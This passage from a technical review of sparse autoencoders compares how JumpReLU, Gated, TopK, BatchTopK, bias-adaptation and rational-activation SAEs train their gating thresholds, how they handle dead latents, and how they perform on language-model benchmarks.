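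Bandwidth may account for part of the contrast. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to an open-source library that implements both recipes, suggests training on at least 2 billion tokens with the original recipe. Its example sets the bandwidth ε to 0.01 for activations scaled to a norm of √n. This is about six times narrower than the JumpReLU paper's bandwidth, relative to the spread of pre-activations along a random direction. The guide recommends a larger bandwidth, and possibly a higher initial threshold, if L0 does not fall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the original L0 penalty but set both the bandwidth and the initial threshold to 1.0. Their SAEs trained well on synthetic data, with few dead latents.

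A mixture of the recipes did less well in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trained cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict the outputs of a model's layers from latents shared across them. One model combined the quadratic L0 penalty of McDougall and colleagues with Anthropic's auxiliary loss, described below. This model left 32.2% of the variance unexplained with 452 active latents, while a model that selected the largest activations across a batch during training left 29.0% unexplained with 289. Anthropic's auxiliary loss was therefore not enough to make the L0-trained model competitive on this harder task.

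### Keeping latents alive

A latent that never fires gets no ordinary gradient on its encoder row, and a surrogate gradient for the threshold alone doesn't update that row. A surrogate that also reaches the encoder could help more when the window is wide than when it is narrow. At θ = 0.1 and ε = 2, the window extends down to −0.9, so the reconstruction error could train the encoder rows of many latents that are currently off.

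Some latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this to the average activation vector μ. A latent's initial pre-activation is a constant, w·μ, plus a part that varies with the input. If the constant is very negative, no input can switch the latent on. They derived the expected share of such latents as

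Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is the size of the mean relative to the variation around it, and 4.26 corresponds to 100,000 test inputs. At γ = 1, about one latent in 100,000 is dead. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, the share is 39%, and it approaches half as γ grows. The formula assumes normally distributed variation, but across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ ranked the actual death rates well (a rank correlation of 0.82).

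These latents can recover if the SAE's bias learns to cancel the mean, but Simon and colleagues found that this happens very slowly when γ is large. Subtracting the mean from the data beforehand cut the initial share of dead latents in AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. That experiment used TopK SAEs, in which a latent can also die by never ranking among the largest.

Anthropic's initialisation addresses the same problem by setting each latent's bias from data. It runs part of the data through the new encoder and chooses each bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/M of inputs, where M is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents then fire on each input, whatever M is. A latent whose row points away from the mean gets a higher bias, so training doesn't have to cancel the offset first. The penalty coefficient also starts at zero and rises throughout training, which gives latents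 time to learn before the penalty is strongest.

The encoder rows start out very short. Anthropic initialises the encoder as the transposed decoder multiplied by n/M, where n is the dimension of the activations. With n = 4,096 and M = 131,072, each row has a length of about 0.018, and its pre-activation typically varies by about the same amount. A window of width 2 contains nearly every sample at this stage, so the threshold's surrogate is initially far from the narrow-window estimate of the expected loss. The surrogate becomes more selective as the rows grow.

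The starting threshold is ambiguous. Anthropic defines t as the logarithm of the threshold and sets it to 0.1, which implies θ = 1.105, while SAELens sets θ itself to 0.1. The choice affects how much of the tanh penalty reaches the encoder. Decoder columns start with a length of about 0.58, so the weakest active latent has an effective size of 0.64 when θ = 1.105, where the penalty's slope is about 0.1, and 0.06 when θ = 0.1, where the slope is about 3.8.

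For latents that go silent later, Anthropic adds what it calls the pre-act loss. *Sparse but Wrong* writes it as

λ_P Σ ReLU(θ − z) · ‖d‖

Whenever a latent is inactive, this loss raises its pre-activation z and lowers its threshold, however far apart they are. Anthropic's formula uses the output f instead of z. Since f is 0 for an inactive latent, that version would lower the threshold but, with ordinary derivatives, would not change the encoder. A latent whose pre-activations are always negative could then never recover. The loss's name and purpose suggest that Anthropic meant z.

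The coefficient λ_P is only 0.000003 because the loss acts on nearly every input, while a healthy latent gets its usual gradient only from the few inputs on which it fires. For a dead latent, this loss provides the only gradient, and Adam scales that small gradient up to a step of normal size. At Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002, the latent's bias can rise by 1 over about 5,000 steps.

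The pre-act loss provides no information about what a dead latent should represent. It raises the latent's bias and turns its encoder row towards the average input until the latent fires. The reconstruction error begins to shape the latent only after that. AuxK, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced for TopK SAEs, instead trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK did not speed up the recovery of latents with permanently negative pre-activations. The pre-act loss might, because it acts directly on the biases of those latents.

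*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which trained cross-layer transcoders on image models, uses a less selective version. Its loss sums −z over all latents, with no cutoff at the threshold, so it also pushes up the pre-activations of latents that are already on.

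## Can a gate be trained without a surrogate derivative?

Researchers have trained gates without a surrogate derivative in at least four ways: giving the gate a second task with an ordinary gradient, choosing the active latents by rank, adjusting each bias according to how often its latent fires, and replacing the step with a smooth curve. None of these methods minimises quite the same loss as a JumpReLU SAE.

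### A second reconstruction for the gate

The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes two numbers for each latent. Let v be the centred input, w the latent's encoder row and a a positive scale factor. Then

π = w·v + b_gate

q = a(w·v) + b_mag

f = H(π) · ReLU(q)

The sign of π decides whether the latent is on, and q sets its size. Both use the same direction w, so the SAE has only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary one. The bias b_gate is a pure gating bias, and the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient. The training loss therefore has two extra terms:

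L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(π) + ‖x − stop(W_dec) ReLU(π) − stop(b_dec)‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The other two depend on ReLU(π), which rises smoothly with b_gate whenever the latent is on, so b_gate gets an ordinary gradient. In effect, the gate is trained as part of a plain ReLU SAE that uses the main decoder. The L1 penalty shrinks this SAE's outputs, as it does in any SAE, but the main reconstruction uses only their signs. The stop function keeps the decoder from adapting to the shrunken outputs.

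In the first section's example, m is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct output is m itself. With λ = 0.3, the two extra terms are smallest when ReLU(π) falls λ/2 short of m, so b_gate settles at −0.15. The latent switches on at m = 0.15 and, with a = 1 and b_mag = 0, outputs m at full size. An L0 penalty with the same λ would put the threshold at 0.548. The two values of λ are not directly comparable, because this loss penalizes how far the gate is open, while L0 penalizes any open gate equally. But the two do treat borderline samples differently, since the penalty for a gate that is open by only 0.01 is 0.003 under this loss and 0.3 under L0.

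The trained function is a JumpReLU. Since π is positive exactly when q exceeds b_mag − a·b_gate, the latent outputs JumpReLU(q) with

θ = b_mag − a·b_gate

provided that θ is not negative. In the example, θ = 0 + 0.15. A Gated SAE and a JumpReLU SAE can therefore compute the same thing and differ only in how they learn it.

Training the gate this way requires a second pass through the decoder, which adds 50% to the compute for each update. The whole training run usually slows down by much less, because most of the time goes to generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk.

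Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a one-layer language model. Letting the extra reconstruction train the decoder made the SAE worse, which supports confining the L1 penalty to the gate. Removing the scale factor a made it slightly worse, and so did giving the gate and the size separate directions, even though that added 50% more parameters.

To test whether correcting activation sizes alone explained the improvement over ordinary SAEs, they also froze a trained ReLU SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's output. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage, so most of the gain came from better encoder and decoder directions. ProLU's scale-consistent function could likewise help mainly by changing which directions the SAE learns.

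Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the method to latents that can be negative. An ordinary SAE needs two latents for an axis such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Their latent is on and positive when π > δ₊, on and negative when π < −δ₋, and off in between. The second reconstruction uses the amount by which π passes a threshold:

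ReLU(π − δ₊) − ReLU(−π − δ₋)

The sparsity penalty uses the sum of the same two parts. If π = 0.8 and δ₊ = 0.5, the excess is 0.3, and raising δ₊ to 0.51 lowers it to 0.29. Each threshold therefore has an ordinary gradient, even though the latent's output doesn't change.

When Wieciech and colleagues removed the second reconstruction, 98% of the latents died. The loss formula suggests that this happened because the penalty always pushes the gate towards closing, and only the second reconstruction pushes its thresholds the other way. Even with the full loss, some SAEs with 32,768 latents collapsed on SmolLM3-3B and reconstructed its activations far worse than a constant guess. Starting from small thresholds and resetting those of dead latents prevented the collapse. The design also assumes that opposite directions belong together, but in a blinded check, raters could seldom name an opposition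 between a latent's two sides.

### Selection by rank

A TopK SAE has no threshold to train. For each input, it keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so the cutoff is the k-th largest pre-activation. It is trained on reconstruction error alone. The encoder rows of the k selected latents get the ordinary gradient, as though the selection were fixed. This gradient omits the change in loss from swapping one latent for another, just as it omits the effect of threshold crossings in a JumpReLU encoder. TopK removes the threshold parameter, which could learn only from those crossings.

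Latents that are not selected get no gradient, so many die. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. When they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added the AuxK loss, 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents. AuxK usually uses the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations and has a weight of 1/32.

TopK's built-in goal is an L0 of exactly k on every input, however simple or complex the input is. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this to an average. For a batch of n inputs, they keep the n × k largest activations in the whole batch. With k = 2 and a batch of two inputs:

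| Input | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.3 | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 |
| B | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9 |

On GPT-2, Bussmann and colleagues found that some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. The marker at the start of each text, which carries little information, activated very few.

During training, whether a latent is on for input A depends on what else is in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest activation kept in each of many batches and average these values. For example, averaging the 0.9 from the batch above with 0.7 from a second batch would give a threshold of 0.8. The SAE then runs as a JumpReLU SAE with that one threshold for all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses exact selection during training and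 an estimated threshold afterwards.

An ordinary TopK SAE can also have a threshold. Some are published with one, the k-th largest pre-activation averaged over many tokens. For A and B, the average of 1.5 and 0.4 is 0.95, which would leave three latents on for A and none for B. The total is three instead of four, so a measured threshold only approximates the intended L0, and only for data similar to that used to measure it.

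BatchTopK is similar to an L0 penalty. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK and BatchTopK in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which here are the penalty per active latent at which the constraint just holds. TopK has a separate multiplier for every input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch, as a JumpReLU SAE does with its λ. If the latents' outputs are accurate and their directions don't overlap, the largest activations are also the most useful, and the best threshold is √λ as before. A cutoff of 0.8 then corresponds to λ = 0.64. If directions do overlap, selection by rank may keep a large activation that adds little to what other latents already supply.

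The shared cutoff is also less flexible than a threshold for each latent. Training can make a latent easier or harder to switch on by changing its encoder bias or the norm of its encoder row, but both also change the size of its output. This is a mild form of the conflict that a separate gating bias resolves.

### Adjusting a bias by counting

A gating bias has a direct effect on how often its latent fires, and that is easy to measure. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, use the measurement in place of a gradient. They exclude the SAE's biases from the optimiser, give each latent a target frequency and update its bias about every 50 training steps:

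if the latent fires more often than its target, b ← max(b − γ₋r, −1)

if it fires on less than one input in a million, b ← min(b + γ₊r̄, 0)

Here r is the latent's largest pre-activation since the last update, and r̄ is the average of r over the live latents in its group. The constants γ₋ and γ₊ act as learning rates. With both set to 0.01 for illustration, and a group of three latents with a target of 5%:

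| Latent | Fires on | r | b before | b after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% of inputs | 0.6 | −0.200 | −0.206 |
| 2 | 2% of inputs | 0.4 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| 3 | none | 0 | −0.300 | −0.295 |

Latent 1 switches off on inputs where its pre-activation was between 0 and 0.006. Latent 2 doesn't change because the target is only an upper limit. Latent 3 uses the group's average of 0.5 because its own largest pre-activation gives no information about scale. The counts take little extra compute because training already computes the pre-activations.

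Chen and colleagues remove the need to tune λ but have to set a target for how often each latent fires. They divide the latents into equal groups and halve the target from one group to the next, starting at a value such as 10%. A very common concept may need a latent that fires more often than even the highest target. The lower limit of −1 stops the rule from cutting such a latent's bias until it never fires.

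A simplified version of the bias adaptation algorithm provably recovers the true directions when the data are sparse, non-negative mixtures of those directions and several further conditions hold. The proof does not identify a loss that the bias updates minimise.

A bias in large language models works in a similar way, and there the theory does identify such a function. A mixture-of-experts model contains layers made of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. A router gives each expert a score for each token and sends the token to the K experts with the highest scores. Left alone, the router tends to favour a few experts, which wastes hardware and leaves the others undertrained. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, add a bias b_i to each expert's score s_i:

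select expert i if s_i + b_i is among the K largest

weight its output by s_i

The bias decides only whether the expert takes part, like the gating bias in ProLU, and after each batch it moves by a fixed step:

b_i ← b_i + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

The load is the number of tokens sent to the expert, and u = 0.001. Suppose 400 tokens each go to one of four experts, and the loads are 180, 100, 70 and 50. The average is 100, so the biases change by −0.001, 0, +0.001 and +0.001. If all the biases started at zero, a token that scored 0.6000 for the busiest expert and 0.5985 for the third now has biased scores of 0.5990 and 0.5995, so it goes to the third expert instead. That expert's output is still weighted by the original score of 0.5985.

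The usual alternative is to add a balancing loss, which multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average score and sums the results. The share is a sum of step functions and has no gradient, so the loss acts by lowering the scores of busy experts. Those scores also weight the experts' outputs, so balancing interferes with prediction. In a model with 1 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than average with the balancing loss and 4% more with the bias. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9.56 with the loss and 9.50 with the bias.

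They also tried steps proportional to the imbalance, which made the loads slightly more even but did not improve perplexity, so they kept the fixed step. With u = 0.0001 the biases adapted too slowly early in training, and with u = 0.01 they fluctuated later. The rule is still in use. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes a model in which this bias gets no gradient and the router learns only through the output weights of the selected experts.

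Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, worked out what the rule optimises. They start from an assignment problem: choose K experts for each token so that the total score is as high as possible and every expert gets the same load, L. The biases are prices in this problem. Choosing the best experts at given prices leaves a function of the biases alone:

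D(b) = Σ over tokens (sum of the K largest s_i + b_i) − L Σ b_i

Its derivative with respect to b_i is the expert's load minus L. This is 80 for the busiest expert above, so gradient descent lowers that expert's bias. Dividing the derivative by its absolute value gives the fixed step. D has no jumps, because a token changes experts exactly when their biased scores are equal. The routing bias therefore gets a useful gradient from D, although its gradient from the model's prediction loss is zero almost everywhere. This method needs no surrogate derivative, but training the bias adds no information about whether an expert is good for a token beyond what the scores already express.

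Han and Zhong prove that, with fixed scores and a small enough u, every load eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of L, where E is the number of experts. In their experiments, E was 64 and L was about 24,600, so the loads would be almost perfectly balanced. But the proof requires u to be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' score gaps. All gaps lie between −1 and 1, and a batch has about 262,000 tokens, so at least two gaps must be within 0.000008 of each other. This means u must be below about 0.000004, far less than the 0.001 used in practice. For scores that change during training, they prove a separate bound under certain shrinking step sizes.

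Han and Zhong's experiments don't entirely agree with Wang's. Of the four methods they compared, the balancing loss gave the most even loads but the worst predictions. The difference may be due to the strength of the loss, since Han and Zhong settled on a coefficient of 1 and Wang's comparison used 0.001. In both sets of experiments, prediction loss was worse with the balancing loss than with the fixed-step bias.

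An equal load is a sensible target for experts because they run on identical hardware. But concepts occur at very different rates, and no one knows a concept's rate before the SAE has found it, so Chen's target frequencies are guesses that the encoder has to adapt to.

Another kind of feedback leaves the individual frequencies free and controls only their sum. The λ controller of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso works this way. Its running average of L0 gives each new batch a weight of 1%. Unless L0 is already moving towards the target, the gap between that average and the target sets the fraction by which λ changes:

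Δ = 0.0003 · tanh(10 · |average − target| / target)

With a target of 30 active latents and an average of 36, tanh(2) is 0.96 and λ rises by 0.029% per batch. At that rate, λ doubles in about 2,400 batches, just over 1% of the training run. The controller keeps λ between a hundredth and a hundred times its initial value. It only sets the penalty for an active latent, and gradient descent still has to determine which latents are worth the penalty. So a JumpReLU SAE still needs a pseudo-derivative with this controller, but an L1 SAE doesn't.

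### Replacing the step with a smooth curve

If the activation function has no jump, its threshold has an ordinary gradient. The hard concrete gate gets part of the way by being soft over a middle range. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, instead let training choose the shape of the whole activation function. For a pre-activation z, a latent outputs

f = C_out · max(0, P(t)/Q(t)), with t = z/C_in

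P is a polynomial of degree 9. Q is 1 plus a sum of powers of |t| up to the eighth, with non-negative coefficients, so it never falls below 1 and the ratio has no poles. All latents share the 18 coefficients and two scales, so the whole SAE gains only 20 parameters.

A latent is on where P is positive. Its output passes through zero where P changes sign, so moving that point changes the output gradually. The curve can still rise steeply enough there to imitate a jump. Only samples on the steep part then give much information about where the rise should be, much as only samples inside a narrow window contribute to the gradient of a JumpReLU threshold. Unlike with JumpReLU, the forward pass uses the same curve as the gradient, so the gradient is exact for the function that the SAE computes. The drawback is that samples on the steep part get outputs between zero and full size.

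One shared activation curve cannot have a separate threshold for each latent, so the method moves the thresholds into the weights. It divides each latent's encoder row and bias by its threshold θ, then subtracts 1 from the bias and multiplies the decoder column by θ. Every latent then switches on at 0, where its activation jumps to 1. With θ = 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.7 becomes 0.4, the activation function maps this to 1.4, and the 0.5 scaling in the decoder column returns it to 0.7.

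This step presupposes thresholds that already exist. Yin, Townsend and colleagues always start from a trained SAE, called the teacher, fit the curve to its activation function and then fine-tune everything. If the teacher is a JumpReLU SAE, a surrogate gradient has already found its thresholds. To separate the effect of the curve from that of the extra training, they repeated the fine-tuning with the curve frozen. These are the reconstruction errors, multiplied by 100, for one set of SAEs on Pythia-160m, a small language model:

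| Teacher | Teacher's error | Fine-tuned, frozen curve | Fine-tuned, trained curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

With the ReLU teacher, which has no gate, most of the improvement came from training the activation curve. Teachers that already had a gate left little room for improvement. Starting from a plain ReLU, gradient descent bent the curve into a smooth jump just above zero. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore produce something close to a gate when the activation function is free to change shape.

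The best rational SAE is provably never worse than the best ReLU SAE at the same average L0, because ReLU is a special case. The proofs of an advantage over JumpReLU and TopK need further assumptions about the activations.

Fine-tuning takes 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the number used to train the teacher, and a run lasts between 4 and 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card. L0 still has no useful gradient, so the fine-tuning loss uses a differentiable penalty to steer the SAE toward the teacher's L0. The researchers repeat the run up to three times to match that L0 closely. With the repeats, upgrading one SAE can take about an hour and a half.

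## How well do autoencoders with learned thresholds perform?

At a given sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct a language model's activations about as well as the best alternatives. ProLU SAEs do better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. The training recipes also differ in their sparsity penalties and in how they prevent dead latents, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the surrogate gradient.

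### ProLU on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues trained ReLU, ProLU-ReLU, ProLU-STE, Gated and TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They tried 18 combinations of learning rate and L1 coefficient for each ProLU variant, 20 for ReLU and 15 for Gated. They trained the ReLU SAEs for eight epochs of 6.4 billion tokens, and the ProLU and Gated SAEs for six. The ProLU SAEs therefore got about as much tuning as the other L1-trained SAEs, but less training than the ReLU SAEs.

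With 32,768 latents, ProLU-STE reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0. TopK did better than ProLU-STE and about as well as Gated. With 131,072 latents, TopK also degraded GPT-2's predictions the least. Dead latents don't explain the ranking, because the other SAEs generally had no more of them than the TopK SAEs.

ProLU falls short of TopK in this test, but the test covers ProLU-STE only at very high sparsity. Every ProLU-STE run on GPT-2 ended with fewer than 25 active latents, even with the weakest penalty. Gao and colleagues also used only the L1 penalty, whereas Taggart's best results above an L0 of 25 came from the square-root penalty.

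### JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs at nine places in Gemma 2 9B: the attention output, MLP output and residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) after each of layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had levelled off. The main measure was the rise in the language model's prediction loss, averaged over 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens.

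JumpReLU SAEs raised the language model's loss less than Gated SAEs did at every level of sparsity, and as much as TopK SAEs or slightly less. They also took less compute to train, because they don't need the second decoder pass that Gated SAEs use or the sorting of latents that TopK SAEs use. The researchers called the method a "mild improvement". They presented results for only one model, but mentioned similar preliminary results on the Pythia models.

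When they trained Gated SAEs with the original loss, about 40% of latents were dead at layer 20, despite resampling. A modified loss, which multiplied each latent's L1 penalty by the length of its decoder column, avoided the problem without resampling and reached a similar frontier. Gao and colleagues, however, had found few dead latents in their Gated SAEs. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes this conflict and adds that the published comparisons of Gated and TopK SAEs also differ in their fidelity measures and in how they match SAE sizes.

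People found latents from the three types of SAE about equally easy to interpret. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it responded mostly to a single concept. Each type received 135 of the 405 ratings, and the distribution of answers was similar across types. With samples of this size, a difference of up to about 12 percentage points could arise by chance, so the study rules out only a large gap.

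An automated test covered far more latents, 1,000 from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on text. The predictions correlated slightly better with the real activations for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but the correlation varied widely among latents from the same type of SAE.

### Latents that fire too often

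JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, although they are easier to interpret in sparser SAEs. The pattern was less clear for latents active on over 1% of tokens, and some Gated SAEs had more of these than JumpReLU SAEs did.

Fewer than 0.06% of latents passed the 10% cutoff, which is at most 78 in an SAE of this size. But even a few frequent latents can make up a noticeable part of L0. If 78 latents each fire on at least 10% of tokens, they account for at least 7.8 active latents on an average token, which is over a tenth of an L0 of 75.

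Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the frequent latents may account for JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs. They think a loss designed to remove these latents might push JumpReLU's frontier back towards that of Gated SAEs, which may already be close to the best that SAEs can achieve without frequent latents. McDougall and colleagues later added a penalty on firing frequency to Gemma Scope 2. Training JumpReLU SAEs with and without that penalty, alongside Gated SAEs, would test the idea.

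### Where JumpReLU ties and where it loses

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their synthetic benchmark from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 active at a time. Some directions tend to occur together, and others occur only when a more general "parent" direction is active. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, because a real SAE probably also has fewer latents than the language model has concepts. Across five random seeds for each L0 from 15 to 45, JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored almost the same on both reconstruction and how well the latents matched the known directions.

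Since BatchTopK has a single threshold and no surrogate gradient, the tie suggests that separate, trained thresholds added little on this data.

Learned thresholds may help more in real models at high L0. *Sparse but Wrong* compared the two methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each SAE on a billion tokens. It evaluated them with sparse probing, in which a classifier predicts some property of the text from only a few latents. The methods performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. The paper suggests that this is because each JumpReLU latent can stay near its own correct threshold even when the average L0 is too high.

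*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares JumpReLU with a two-sided version, BiJumpReLU, which did better in every comparison. Each latent in a BiJumpReLU SAE has a positive and a negative threshold, and it is active when its pre-activation is above the first or below the second. The comparisons cover eight combinations of model and dataset, including two image generators. Fidelity is the share of the activations' variance that an SAE reconstructs, and stability measures how easily its directions can be told apart. Each cell below gives fidelity and then stability, both multiplied by 100.

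| Model and data | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU | BiJumpReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wikipedia | 75.5 / 85.6 | 88.7 / 39.3 | 94.9 / 98.4 | 97.3 / 99.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Wikipedia | 77.4 / 82.8 | 87.1 / 51.1 | 94.5 / 82.7 | 95.7 / 99.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Wikidata | 86.7 / 86.2 | 90.6 / 53.7 | 92.5 / 93.7 | 96.9 / 99.1 |

JumpReLU beat TopK by a wide margin on all three rows, but the stability score depends heavily on L0. It is the largest quantile q at which

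μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1)

where μ_q is the overlap between directions at that quantile and K_q is the number of active latents. With 50 active latents the overlap has to be below 1/99, and with 20 it only has to be below 1/39. The TopK SAEs always had 50, which makes the test hard for them to pass. The main results give no L0 for the other SAEs, so they don't establish a ranking at equal sparsity. BiJumpReLU also has an advantage unrelated to training thresholds, because one of its latents can represent two opposite directions.

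The same results show that fidelity depends heavily on more than the activation function. On Wikipedia text with Gemma 2 2B, the larger of the released Gemma Scope SAEs had a fidelity of 75.5, compared with 94.9 for the JumpReLU SAEs that Hu and colleagues trained, although both use the same activation function. Hu and colleagues suggest that the released SAEs may not be well suited to the test text.

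*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found a similar effect by removing individual latents and measuring the damage to Gemma 2 2B's predictions. Removing latents from a JumpReLU SAE did slightly more damage than removing them from TopK SAEs of the same width. The difference was much larger between two kinds of JumpReLU SAE trained with different recipes, with a median damage of 0.51 for Gemma Scope and 2.06 for SAEs from the wider research community, on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Decoder column lengths may explain part of this gap, since Gemma Scope fixes them at one.

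JumpReLU also lost to batch-wide selection in the cross-layer transcoders described earlier.

### Which kind do researchers release?

Google has used JumpReLU for both of its large public SAE collections. For the newer one, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) combined it with Matryoshka training, which arranges the latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the input on its own. This encourages the smallest group to learn general concepts.

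Other developers have chosen TopK. Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, uses it, according to Barez and colleagues. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also uses TopK and keeps either 50 or 100 latents active on each input. It covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters. A separate group at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, used JumpReLU for its own Qwen3 SAEs.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* justifies its choice of JumpReLU by citing the "slight Pareto improvement" described in Gemma Scope, whose developers had relied on the original JumpReLU comparison, so its choice is not independent evidence for JumpReLU. This pattern is common in the field. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes progress as a series of small comparisons on indirect measures, in which later work builds on whichever variant won.

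### Does a better frontier give more useful latents?

Good reconstruction at a low L0 doesn't guarantee useful latents. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an SAE with unlimited latents could use a different one for every input. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its latents would not show how the inputs are related.

*SAEBench* (2025) scores SAEs on eight measures, including whether latents separate related concepts and whether they help remove knowledge from a model. It found that gains on the usual indirect measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on those usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with SAE size.

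The synthetic benchmark makes the gap easier to measure because the true directions are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest true direction and computed an F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Matryoshka SAEs had the best score, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor detection. When the true directions overlapped more, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at detection, so they were exploiting the overlap instead of finding the directions.

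No type of SAE came close to classifiers trained with the correct labels, which averaged 0.974. Improving the gate therefore has limited practical value when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods in that situation and see SAEs mainly as tools for discovering unknown concepts.

Even SAEs with the same activation function and nearly identical reconstruction can differ in usefulness. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B with versions that choose latents by the angle between the input and each encoder row. The share of variance explained differed by at most 0.4%, but the angle-based versions did much better at sparse probing. In further tests at matched L0, choosing latents by angle improved single-latent probing by 5 to 7% in TopK SAEs.

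The Qwen3 SAEs use JumpReLU. Their developers found latents that were active in refusals and used them to steer the models towards refusing requests. This shows that JumpReLU latents can influence behaviour, but not that latents from another kind of SAE would have worked less well. The probing comparison in *Sparse but Wrong* is more direct evidence for JumpReLU.

Small differences between types of SAE are also hard to distinguish from chance. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their latents. Few comparisons check whether the difference between types exceeds the difference between seeds.

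### What do the comparisons say about the surrogate?

No published benchmark compares ProLU with JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out because Gao and colleagues had found that it reconstructed less well than Gated and TopK. That was a reasonable way to save compute, but the earlier result came from GPT-2 small with an L1 penalty, while JumpReLU used an L0 penalty. If JumpReLU beats Gated and Gated beats ProLU, the difference between JumpReLU and ProLU could come from the penalty, the surrogate gradient or both.

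| Penalty | ProLU's surrogates | Window around the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Taggart; Gao and colleagues | Tried by the JumpReLU researchers, no published figures |
| L0 | No published results | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |

The only information about the top right cell comes from an online discussion of the JumpReLU paper, where one of the paper's authors recalled that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 made the frontier worse. The author also recalled that the result was certainly not much better than Gated. This suggests that most of JumpReLU's lead over Gated comes from the L0 penalty.

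A simple case shows why a gate might be worth little under an L1 penalty. As shown earlier, this penalty makes the best output λ/2 smaller than the correct value c (or 0, if c is below λ/2). If the pre-activation equals c before the encoder bias is added, a plain ReLU with a bias of −λ/2 produces this output. The best threshold is then zero, and an accurate gradient would move the threshold there, removing the gate. With an L0 penalty, the best output is c when c exceeds √λ and 0 otherwise, which requires a jump at √λ. Interference between latents complicates this in a real SAE, but the calculation agrees with Taggart's finding that ReLU SAEs did best when judged by squared error and L1.

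The penalty and the surrogate overlap as explanations, because an L0 penalty has no effect on the threshold without a surrogate. The improvement is therefore partly due to the surrogate, which makes the better penalty usable. It is still unknown whether the surrogate has to estimate the expected loss's slope accurately, or whether a cruder rule such as Taggart's would do as well with the same penalty.

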